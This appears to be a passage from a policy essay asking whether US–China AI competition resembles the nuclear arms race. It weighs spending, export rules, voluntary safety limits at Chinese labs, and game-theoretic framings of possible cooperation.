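Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and control in AI than in the nuclear arms race, and take the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that even Washington has not consistently been racing. The autumn's export rules bring both countries somewhat closer to the nuclear pattern. So does Trump's June order, which created a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models. But the order explicitly rejects compulsory licensing, and its scheme is voluntary, whereas a government running a new Manhattan Project would not let the leading laboratories refuse to take part.

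Spending is the clearest sign of a race on the American side. The four companies' $650 billion is about 2% of American GDP, while spending on the atomic bomb reached 0.4% of national income in 1944. The comparison is rough, because some of the money pays for ordinary cloud services and for data centres abroad. The companies also expect customers to pay for what they build, so their spending is better evidence of a commercial race than of a race between states.

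Neither country has publicly ordered developers to cut safety work to go faster. The nearest American example is a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. This pressures companies to drop some restrictions on use, but it doesn't address the speed of development. That same month, the US government put security before speed when it temporarily took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

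Two Chinese companies have recently accepted limits on powerful models, which one would not expect from companies under orders to win at any cost. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 in stages to reduce misuse, eWeek reports. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. These precautions are modest, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored far above its predecessor's 33% and nobody can recall weights once they are public.

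A secret programme might leave few or none of these signs, as was mostly true of the original Manhattan Project. Hiding one today would be harder, because frontier AI needs large data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the 60 largest that are operating or under construction. But those 60 account for only 27% of the world's AI computing power, so a secret project could still be spread across many smaller sites.

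### A dilemma, an assurance game or neither

The answer seems to differ by subject. Each government has reason to keep humans in charge of military decisions if it trusts the other to do the same, as in an assurance game. Each also benefits from a channel for reporting incidents, whatever else it does. The two governments have made the most progress on these subjects, although they have little to verify without a written military agreement.

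Chips look more like a prisoner's dilemma, or a plain conflict of interest. Washington extends its lead by restricting China's supply even if China restricts nothing, and China gains by evading the restrictions even if Washington relaxes them.

Neither government has publicly offered to slow frontier AI development if the other does. Such an offer would be the clearest evidence of an assurance game. Its absence might mean that each would race even if the other held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But it might also mean that neither government thinks the danger is great enough to justify slowing down, even together. In that case they would be in neither game, because both would rather race each other than slow down together.

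The last explanation fits what the leaders have said at least as well as the other two. Trump has played down calls for a slowdown, and Rapley thinks Chinese officials see loss of control mainly as an American problem, because the breakthrough Amodei fears does not yet appear close in China. If both governments think this way, inspections would not be enough to slow them, since neither yet wants the agreement inspectors would check. They would first need evidence that changed their view of the danger, such as shared safety test results or a serious accident reported through the new channel.
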